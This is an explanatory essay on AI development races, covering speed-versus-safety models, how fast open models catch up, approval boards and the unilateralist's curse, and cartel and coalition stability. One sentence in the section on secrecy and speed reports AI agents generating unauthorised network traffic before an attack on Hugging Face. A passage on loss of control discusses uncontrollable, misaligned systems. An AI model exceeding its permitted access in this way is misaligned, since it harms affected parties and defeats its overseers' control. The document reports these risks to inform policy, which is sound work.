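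Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.9, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.009. But its AI also becomes slightly more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits overall from cutting safety, and the other team has the same incentive. They stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the reduction are both 0.005.

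The result is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team still wins only half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each team's expected payoff would have been 0.5.

When µ is smaller than en, the equilibrium safety level for n teams is µ/(en) and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). Otherwise every team chooses complete safety. Enmity and the number of teams affect the risk only through their product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk as much as halving the number of teams. In the two-team example, halving the enmity brings the risk to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups and nations could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

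### What the teams know

In the second version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A weak team now takes bigger risks than a strong one. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, and the stronger team always wins. The winner's capability is the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1, which averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third and the chance of disaster is 67%.

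In the third version, all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that e = 1 again and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.3, and it would prefer a success rate of almost 30% to a certain loss. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 before the runner-up gives up.

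The formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ = 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safest throughout when the teams are ignorant, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A race between five teams is more dangerous than a race between two in every row of the table, but not for every value of µ.

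Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, but their formula has a range where this is not true. With e = 0.5 and µ = 2, two, three or four teams all choose complete safety, and only a fifth team raises the risk, to 20%. When each team knows its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams cut safety in this version and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Extra teams start to lower the risk at a µ of about 3.8, where the risk is already low.

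In the no-information case with µ = 1 and e = 1, removing a team lowers the risk more when there are fewer teams to begin with. The risk is 80% for five teams, 75% for four, 67% for three and 50% for two. A lone team has nobody to beat, so it would choose complete safety. Going from five teams to four therefore removes 5 percentage points of risk, while going from two to one removes 50. By this reasoning, a closed group of five or six companies would still leave most of the risk from racing in place.

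In the model, a team can make its system safe simply by choosing to, which strongly favors the lone team. A real monopolist might want a safe system but not know how to build one.

### Newer models of the number of firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

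They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Below that number, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, may make them safer, because they can then pursue both safety and speed. A policy that first cuts the number of developers and then rations their chips could therefore partly defeat its own purpose.

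Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the effect in an illustrative scenario. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going faster adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's value, but a lab counts only its own share of that loss. Going faster also improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

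Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of what the labs can win altogether. In the scenario, this minimum is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

For a single lab, the formula reduces to the discount rate, 0.25% a month. Three labs have the same minimum under a common rule that sets one research share for all of them, and the probability of catastrophe then falls to 6%. A common rule thus reduces the risk far more than excluding one of the three labs does. Even a rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months lowers the probability to 47%, slightly below the figure for two racing labs.

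Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model around it, so these percentages are not forecasts. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69. Gan also assumes at first that an extra lab adds hazard only by changing how fast the labs go. If every lab brings a fixed hazard of its own, each may do less capability research as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

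One of his results shows that excluding developers is only one way to remove the reward for being first. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so the result is more useful as a benchmark than as a plan.

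Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. It is unclear how strongly this incentive to wait affects frontier AI companies, whose behaviour so far looks more like releasing too early.

### Whether rivals can see each other stop

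The number of firms matters less if each can see what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but never past the point where a firm would rather stop than continue alone. At that point, either firm can safely stop first because the other will stop too. The argument extends to more than two firms.

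If news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The same is true of every equilibrium if the firms trust each other too little, meaning each thinks its rival is probably of a kind that never stops.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance was safest, but the two models concern different information. In the older model, teams learn how close their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas firms in the newer one see what their rivals do and can respond. An inspector who confirms that a lab has paused could therefore reduce the danger, while a leaked report that the lab is only just ahead could increase it.

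Whether firms race also depends on the size of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. Racing is the equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, pacing is the equilibrium when it is high, and either is possible in between. Hiding internal capabilities makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up.

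*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between two countries, in which each country's chance of winning depends on its lead and on whether it races or pauses. Suppose the model's uncertainty is set so that two level countries each have a 50% chance, and a country that races alone has 73%. If one country instead has a lead that gives it an 88% chance when both pause, racing alone would add only 7 percentage points to its chance but 15 to the laggard's. The leader has less to gain from racing, which supports the idea that a clear lead allows caution, but the laggard has more reason than the leader to break a pause. If losing the race safely is almost as good as winning it, neither has much reason to race.

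There is a little experimental evidence on the laggard's incentive. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to being behind, but the finding came from an exploratory analysis of a short, stylised race. Every version of the experiment included a rival, so it doesn't show what happens when the number of rivals changes.

### One Western project or several

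The models leave out most of what a government would have to consider before merging its AI companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares how a single project and several projects would affect racing within the West, racing with China, the security of the AI models, and the concentration of power. It is a rough research note and uses "Western" mostly to mean American.

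A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. Regulation could also slow down several companies without merging them, so the fair comparison is between one project and several well-regulated ones. Rivalry also helps safety in some ways, since companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers with safer products.

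A single Western project could widen or narrow the West's lead over China. Combining all Western computing power might speed up the project and enlarge its lead, and a country with a large lead has time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But the project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. China might combine its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Western one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that created the project to beat China could also find it politically hard to stop just before the finish, even with a comfortable lead.

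Merging developers into one project could also either improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more attractive target, and attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it were very large, its staff and buildings could give attackers more ways in than several small projects would. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. Forethought thinks that one project would make theft harder for most attackers, but perhaps not for China, which has the means and would have a stronger motive.

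The effect on power is the clearest of the four. If a single project had no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government, and so less of a check on it. Forethought worries most about a coup. Rules could require the project to share its models, but those rules would be easier to reverse than competitive pressure, which forces companies to sell good products to survive.

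Forethought thinks nobody should be confident that a single project would be good. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It says this guess could be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up, if regulation fails to slow several companies, or if only a single project can be secured. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

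Forethought disagrees that rising costs will leave only one project, which some people give as a reason to plan for one now. Higher costs mean fewer projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can share the revenue and both make a profit. A government can also prevent the leader from pulling too far ahead, for example by requiring it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

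### The objection from loss of control

The most important reply is that the analysis gives too little weight to losing control of AI. Forethought counts this danger mainly as a result of racing, but critics point out that having several projects also means several chances to build a system that nobody can control. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of building one, the chance that at least one did would be about 23%. *Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out this risk, because only the winner can cause a disaster in its model.

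The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. If all five use similar methods and share the same flaw, they are hardly more dangerous than one. A single project that trains many different systems also runs the risk several times. The objection is strongest when the companies are independent, use different methods and do not tell each other about near misses.

The risk of losing control of AI also affects the argument about power, because the people who run the project can stage a coup only if they, not the AI, are in control. Forethought put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and admitted that it had not modelled how this compares with the risks of concentrated power. A reader who thinks loss of control is much more likely could accept nearly all of the analysis and still prefer one project, provided that project would be more careful.

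That condition may not hold. Some critics expect a merger to slow progress greatly, and cite fusion research, where they say big centralised programmes crowded out other designs. Others answer that fusion was simply difficult. The Manhattan Project doesn't settle the question either, because there was almost no Western bomb programme before it to centralise. Also, if a president put someone who did not take the dangers seriously in charge of an American project, no competitor would be left to set a more cautious example.

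Critics reply that Forethought tends to compare one project and several at the same date, when the single project may be more advanced. They say it would be better to compare the two arrangements at the same level of capability, because most of the dangers depend on what an AI can do. A single project might reach that level earlier, with less safety research behind it, or later, with more. Critics add that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, since a thief needs to steal from just one.

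### How quickly outsiders catch up

All the arguments for limiting who may develop frontier AI assume that outsiders will stay behind while the insiders take their time. The best available evidence on whether they will comes from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. Lambert observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026) that all the leading open-weight models now came from China. Their lag behind the frontier is therefore also a rough measure of China's lag, though it leaves out any stronger models that Chinese companies have not released.

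On an index that combines many tests, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in some fields. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October analysis puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly found a lag of about seven months.

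A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model by then scored 60. The real gap is larger, because companies use models internally before releasing them. However, these figures come from a period when the leaders were still improving their models. If the leaders stopped, outsiders would only have to reach a fixed level of ability.

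Suppose the insiders' lead is four to seven months and outsiders keep their present speed. Outsiders would catch up in four to seven months if the insiders stopped completely, and in eight to fourteen if the insiders continued at half speed. The first range is close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. Outsiders might need longer if they rely on copying the insiders' published methods or on training with the output of the insiders' models, because there would be less to copy. They might need less time if the insiders' engineers left to join them.

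### The condition for firms, and for states

Limiting the number of firms works only if someone can block entry. A government can do this on its own territory by controlling licences, chips or large data centres. Without such control, if a group of companies slows down, another company with enough money can enter the race. But a government strong enough to keep newcomers out could usually also limit how fast every developer moves, and in Gan's model such a limit achieves more than removing one of three labs. The case for a closed group of firms then depends on whether a small number is much easier to inspect. It might be, and inspection matters because much depends on seeing whether a rival has really stopped.

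No higher authority can stop a state from entering the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a country but that this is hard beyond its borders. A group of states therefore has to include its main rival, or be so far ahead that the rival can't catch up before the safety work is done. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as one between the United States and China, but acknowledges that smaller states and private companies may also take part. An agreement between the two would have to keep those others out too. If the United States and its allies leave China outside, a lead of four to seven months might cover a short delay, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model, but it would not cover the extra year or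 two that Amodei wants for studying current systems.

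## Does a closed group of approvers make fewer mistakes?

A developer with no rivals to beat can still release a dangerous system because it may believe the system is safe. If several developers each decide for themselves, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits sent to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one had to do so for them to spread and destroy large areas of farmland.

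A closed group of approvers gives fewer people the chance to be wrong, but whether it makes fewer mistakes depends a lot on whether its members decide together or separately.

### When any one actor can go ahead

Suppose a system is dangerous, and each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, all N judge correctly with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one gets it wrong and goes ahead is therefore

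1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 5%, the risk is 5% with one actor, 23% with five and 64% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how harmful the release would be. Each actor's estimate of the release's value is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16% chance of thinking the value is positive. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. One positive estimate is enough for a release, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several unbiased estimates tends to be too high.

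Everyone in this model wants the common good and disagrees only about what would promote it. Pressure from a race would be a problem in addition to the curse, and would probably increase p.

The model assumes that all the actors are considering the same action and that any one of them can bring it about, so it fits some AI decisions better than others. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model nearly meets these assumptions, since anyone can then copy the weights and nobody can take them back. The fit is worse when companies sell access to their own separate AI models, because one may be dangerous and another safe, and a company can withdraw a product it controls.

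### When five members vote

Now suppose that five actors form a board and a release needs three votes. The dangerous release goes ahead only if at least three members make the same mistake at once. With independent errors of 5%, the probability is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.1%

The three terms cover the cases where exactly three, four and five members are mistaken. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which members are mistaken.

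A board can also block a safe release. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting and one objection is enough, the board blocks the safe release 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Under majority rule it does so about 0.9% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides, and cite the veto of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

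A veto can still do more good than harm. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the launch. A held rocket can usually fly later, so a mistaken objection does little harm compared with an explosion. A board that can permanently block an AI release needs to be more careful with its veto than one that can only delay the release for more tests.

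*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how many votes a committee should require to approve a proposal. Majority rule is best if members are as likely to approve a bad proposal as to reject a good one, and the two mistakes matter equally overall. A committee should require more votes as bad proposals become more common or more costly.

By their method, if safe and dangerous proposals are equally common, the board described here should use majority rule until a wrong approval is about 65 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Above that ratio, it should require four votes, and above about 11,000, all five. A ratio that high is conceivable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for most releases.

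### Deciding together or keeping others out

The fall from 23% to 0.1% comes entirely from deciding jointly, since the same five actors are involved in both cases. If a government excludes fifteen of twenty actors but lets the other five decide separately, the risk falls from 64% to 23%. If it keeps all twenty and requires eleven votes, the risk falls below one in a billion. Real errors are never independent enough for the risk to be that low, but requiring joint approval would still reduce it. Adding an actor makes an accident more likely if each can go ahead alone, but less likely if they decide jointly and the new member is competent.

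The board's decision must bind everyone who could make the release. If five of the twenty form a board and the other fifteen remain free to act, the risk is about 54%, nearly all of it from the fifteen. But binding them doesn't require denying them a vote. A licensing law can bind every company, whether or not it is represented on the board. The calculation supports banning releases without the board's permission, but not restricting who may sit on the board.

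Countries face the same problem. Bostrom and colleagues observe that if everyone defers to national law, the country that judges an initiative most favourably is the most likely to allow it. If five countries each had a separate board like the one above, at least one would approve the dangerous release about 0.6% of the time. That is still low, but a country that has no board, or ignores it, could undo most of the benefit.

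### When members make the same mistake

Five people who trained in the same laboratories, read the same test results and own shares in the same companies may well make the same mistakes. If they always do, a board of all five is no more accurate than one member. Whatever its voting rule, it approves a dangerous release 5% of the time and blocks a safe one 10% of the time.

Most boards would fall between this extreme and full independence. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each member's judgement as part shared and part private. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how much is shared, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table applies their model to the five-member board, with the same individual error rates as before.

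| Votes needed | Dangerous release approved, ρ = 0 | Dangerous release approved, ρ = 0.5 | Safe release blocked, ρ = 0 | Safe release blocked, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | 17% | 0.001% | 0.6% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 5.5% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 0.2% | 41% | 29% |

With half of the judgement shared, a majority approves the dangerous release 2.0% of the time, compared with 5% for one person and 0.1% for a board whose members judge independently. A larger board would help only a little. Li and Hai show that the error of an infinitely large majority is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ), where a is each member's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this board the limit is 1.0%. Correlation also makes a veto less obstructive, because the members tend to object to the same releases.

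Li and Hai measured how strongly errors correlate among AI systems, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had average correlations of about 0.6. Repeated runs of a single model had a median correlation of 1.00, so the majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. A five-member board whose members all ask the same AI system to review the evidence may therefore have far fewer than five independent opinions. The study's figures don't measure how often human approvers make the same mistakes.

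A board of current builders would probably err in the same direction, toward building. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to carry out an initiative only because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. A vote limited to those with the means leaves these sceptics out. In AI, this would exclude anyone who decided that frontier systems were too dangerous to build. The remaining voters might all be careful, but they would disproportionately be people who thought building was worth the risk.

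*Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, a 2026 paper on voting theory, describes a 1992 result by Ladha that a majority can become more accurate when groups of voters tend to be wrong on different occasions, even if some voters are poorly informed. A critic who knows somewhat less than the insiders may therefore improve a board more than another insider would.

### Evidence from drug committees

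Much of the evidence on expert approvers comes from the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on difficult drug and device applications. Until 2007 their members voted aloud, one after another. The FDA then made them vote at the same time, partly because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate how often that happened. About half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and 9% of the sequential votes went against the voter's own assessment for this reason. Temporary members were more likely to follow others than regular members were, so bringing in newcomers doesn't guarantee independent votes.

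*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examines the transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions with a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the change. Members also asked each other more questions, shared speaking time more equally and covered more varied topics. This wider discussion explained most of the fall in unanimity. A smaller share of the recommended drugs later left the market or received the FDA's most serious type of warning, even though the committees recommended slightly more drugs. The paper compares the periods before and after a single change, so other differences between them may explain part of the improvement.

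Simultaneous voting doesn't make votes fully independent. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* finds that in divided votes on a panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority under both voting methods. This suggests that something besides the evidence affected the votes, though the effect is hard to explain as simple imitation, since imitators would join the majority.

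These studies show that experts with no fixed common interest can influence each other enough to weaken a vote, and that the procedure matters, but none compares a closed committee with an open one. A closed AI board could also vote simultaneously, but this would not give it knowledge that all its members lack.

### Lifting the curse without closing the group

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, none of which requires a closed group. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often helps, but they may still disagree, or the evidence may be too dangerous to share.

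Actors who cannot talk to each other can discount their own optimism, as a careful bidder does at an auction. Each asks what the release would be worth if all the others had judged it harmful, because only then does its own decision change the outcome. In an example where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make this calculation.

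People can also defer to a joint decision they still disagree with. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest actor decide, would remove the bias toward action. A majority vote is better because it also protects against one person's bad judgement. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

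The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record favours people who acted alone, and quotes a concession to that effect from the original paper. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. The second answer counts against a closed group because it depends on outsiders having a vote.

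Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks existing institutions often limit the problem. In his view, a chemist who finds a promising molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch them. He sees more need for caution with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories. As an example of weak review, he cites research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied partly on reviewers with similar priorities.

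### Secrecy, speed and expertise

A closed group can help when the approvers have to know something dangerous. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the hypothetical example of a few experts who know how to make HIV spread through the air. Outsiders cannot properly judge whether to publish the method without learning it, and telling them all would amount to publishing it. The same problem arises with the details of how a model helps to make a weapon.

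Keeping evidence secret prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes in it, and the secret may not last. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, until the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. A security clearance with published conditions could protect secrets while letting anyone who qualifies join the group of approvers.

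Small groups can also decide faster. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if each of n members explains their view separately to every other member, the time needed grows as n(n − 1). At one hour per explanation, five members need 20 hours and twenty need 380. This is a reason to keep the panel small, but a government could still draw its members from a large, open pool, although rotating them has drawbacks.

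Voting may not be the slowest step. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A faster vote in May would not have helped, because the engineers did not yet understand the problem.

The argument from expertise is that frontier AI is hard to judge and most people who understand it work for the companies that build it. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) raises the possibility that the most knowledgeable members of drug committees also have ties to industry. The evidence on whether such ties distort votes is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* finds a weak association between financial ties and votes for approval when ties are measured narrowly, as the FDA does, and the opposite association when they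 are measured more broadly. It finds stronger effects from members' expertise.

A board can use expertise without reserving every seat for insiders. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that giving competent voters more weight can make a large group reliable, even if every voter keeps at least one vote. However, someone would have to measure competence, and insiders would have an interest in how it is measured.

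The value of expertise also depends on how often the experts err together. Five specialists who are each wrong 2% of the time, always on the same releases, approve a dangerous release 2% of the time. Five less expert members who are each wrong 10% of the time, but independently, approve one by majority 0.9% of the time. If the specialists' errors had a correlation of 0.5 instead, their majority would be wrong about 0.5% of the time, which would make them the better board.

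## Does closing the group reduce conflict among its members?

Approvers on a board can agree on every technical question and still fight over who leads the board, who profits and who keeps a seat. Supporters of closed groups expect a few permanent members to settle such disputes more easily than a large, changing group would. Economic theory partly supports this view, but only if members cannot expel each other and a member who breaks the agreement is worse off for it later.

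### Why a small group may find agreement easier

Economists have mostly studied this question through cartels, in which firms agree to limit competition and keep prices high. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, describe a standard model in which n equal firms share a monopoly profit. A firm that keeps to the agreement gets 1/n of the profit in every period. A firm that secretly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit for one period, after which the others retaliate and nobody profits. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

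(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ 1, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

where δ (delta) is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. With two firms, the agreement holds if that dollar is worth at least 50 cents. With six firms it must be worth 83 cents, and with twenty, 95 cents. A small cartel can thus survive even if its members are fairly impatient.

A small group also has fewer relationships to watch, since six members form 15 pairs while twenty form 190. Fixed membership helps because a member that expects to stay for decades has more future profit to lose than one that may be gone next year. Members can also learn from failure. Swedish breweries negotiated for about a decade with little success before forming a cartel in 1894, and a better organised one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years.

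Larger groups can also cooperate, however. Levenstein and Suslow find many successful cartels in industries with numerous firms, and an industry association almost always helped them. By analogy, twenty AI developers with a well-staffed standards body might cooperate better than six whose executives meet now and then.

The model fits AI badly in one respect, because it assumes that the other members can take away a cheat's advantage once they notice the cheating. A laboratory that secretly keeps training during an agreed slowdown may gain a lead that its rivals can never close, especially if its AI helps to build the next AI system. If the cheat keeps the whole gain permanently, the condition fails for any group of two or more, however patient they are. Keeping the group small then helps only if its members can detect cheating before the cheat secures that gain.

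### When members can expel one another

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) drops the assumption that members' seats are safe. Each member has a fixed amount of power, which could stand for soldiers, money or votes. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. Members want above all to stay in, but they also want a large share of the remaining power, so they prefer partners who are few and weak. No member can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later.

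A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition inside it is both powerful enough to expel the others and able to survive afterwards, meaning that the smaller coalition is itself self-enforcing. A single member counts as self-enforcing because nobody is left to expel.

In a group of three members with power 3, 4 and 5, the first two could expel the third, since their combined power of 7 is more than 5. But the member with power 4 could then expel the member with power 3, who foresees this and refuses to take part. The same reasoning rules out the other two pairs, because the stronger partner would always expel the weaker. No member alone has more than half of the total power, so all three stay.

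If a member with power 10 now joins, the total rises to 22. The original three hold 12 of it, so they can expel the newcomer, which would lose everything despite being the strongest of the four. The three can trust each other afterwards, because none of them would gain by a further purge. The newcomer cannot prevent this by finding allies. It would have more power than any one or two partners combined and could expel them next, so they have no reason to help it.

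A newcomer can be safer if it is weaker. With power 2 instead of 10, it could join the members with power 3 and 4 in expelling the member with power 5, and the remaining three would form a stable coalition. They would prefer this to a coalition that included the expelled member because each would hold a larger share.

In the model, having fewer members does not always mean less conflict. A group of two is unstable unless its members are exactly equal in power, because the stronger can expel the weaker. If members are nearly equal, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, where each is double the previous size plus one. In a group of six, the three strongest can expel the others and then remain stable. Adding a seventh member prevents this, because no three members would then hold half of the power, and any four, five or six who took over would soon split again. These exact sizes depend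 on near-equality, which AI companies do not have, so the more useful finding is that removing a member can destabilise a group.

Stability also depends on each member's power staying the same. If the member with power 5 grows to more than 7, it can expel the 3 and the 4 together. Money, computing power and technical skill can shift between AI companies within months, so a balance that holds when the group closes may not last long.

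Requiring a larger majority for an expulsion can make a member less secure. Suppose three members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and an expulsion requires 70% of the group's total. The two strongest members hold 75% and can expel the weakest. They can do so safely because neither could then expel the other, as the stronger would have only 56% of the remaining power. At a threshold of 80%, no two members have enough power to expel the third.

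### When every seat is safe

A ban on expulsion prevents purges, but members can still fight over what each one gets. Suppose the members with power 3, 4, 5 and 10 keep their seats permanently and divide $100 million by majority vote, with votes proportional to power. The three smaller members can outvote the largest and take about $33 million each. The largest can then offer the smallest $40 million to change sides and keep $60 million itself. But the two middle members can then offer the smallest $50 million and take $25 million each.

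This can go on indefinitely, because for any division of the money, some majority would gain by changing it. The members lose money and time in these disputes, but a member that is outvoted keeps its seat for the next vote.

Members could stop the bidding by fixing the shares at the start and letting nobody change them alone. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models agreements of this kind. In its model, members who have signed act as a single player, and their agreed division never changes. The paper acknowledges that this assumption removes internal politics, and that letting members renegotiate would probably materially change its results on whether everyone eventually joins. Fixed shares are also hard to defend when circumstances change. A company that had a tenth of the group's computing power at signing and now has half will probably ask for more.

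### Evidence from authoritarian rulers

Dictators usually depend on a small circle of allies, and no court can make any of them keep a promise. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, collected data on every authoritarian leader who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 after at least a day in office. This excludes natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. There were 316 such leaders, and he could establish clearly how 303 of them fell:

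| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed somewhat under half of the period's dictators. The common claim that they removed about two thirds is true only of dictators who left by nonconstitutional means, who made up roughly two thirds of the total.

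Svolik attributes the pattern to how a leader gains power over his allies. Their only defence is the threat to overthrow him, and they can't be sure a rebellion would succeed. The leader can exploit this doubt to take a little more power than they agreed to. If he gets away with it several times, as Stalin did, he becomes too strong for them to remove. Secrecy makes this worse because allies may miss a real grab for power or rebel against an imaginary one. Committees with formal rules and regular meetings can help because everyone can see when the leader breaks the rules.

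Svolik's data show that small ruling circles in dictatorships often turn on their leaders. Because Svolik does not compare these dictatorships with ones run by larger or more open groups, the data do not show that closing a group causes this. The figures also leave out the allies whom leaders purged.

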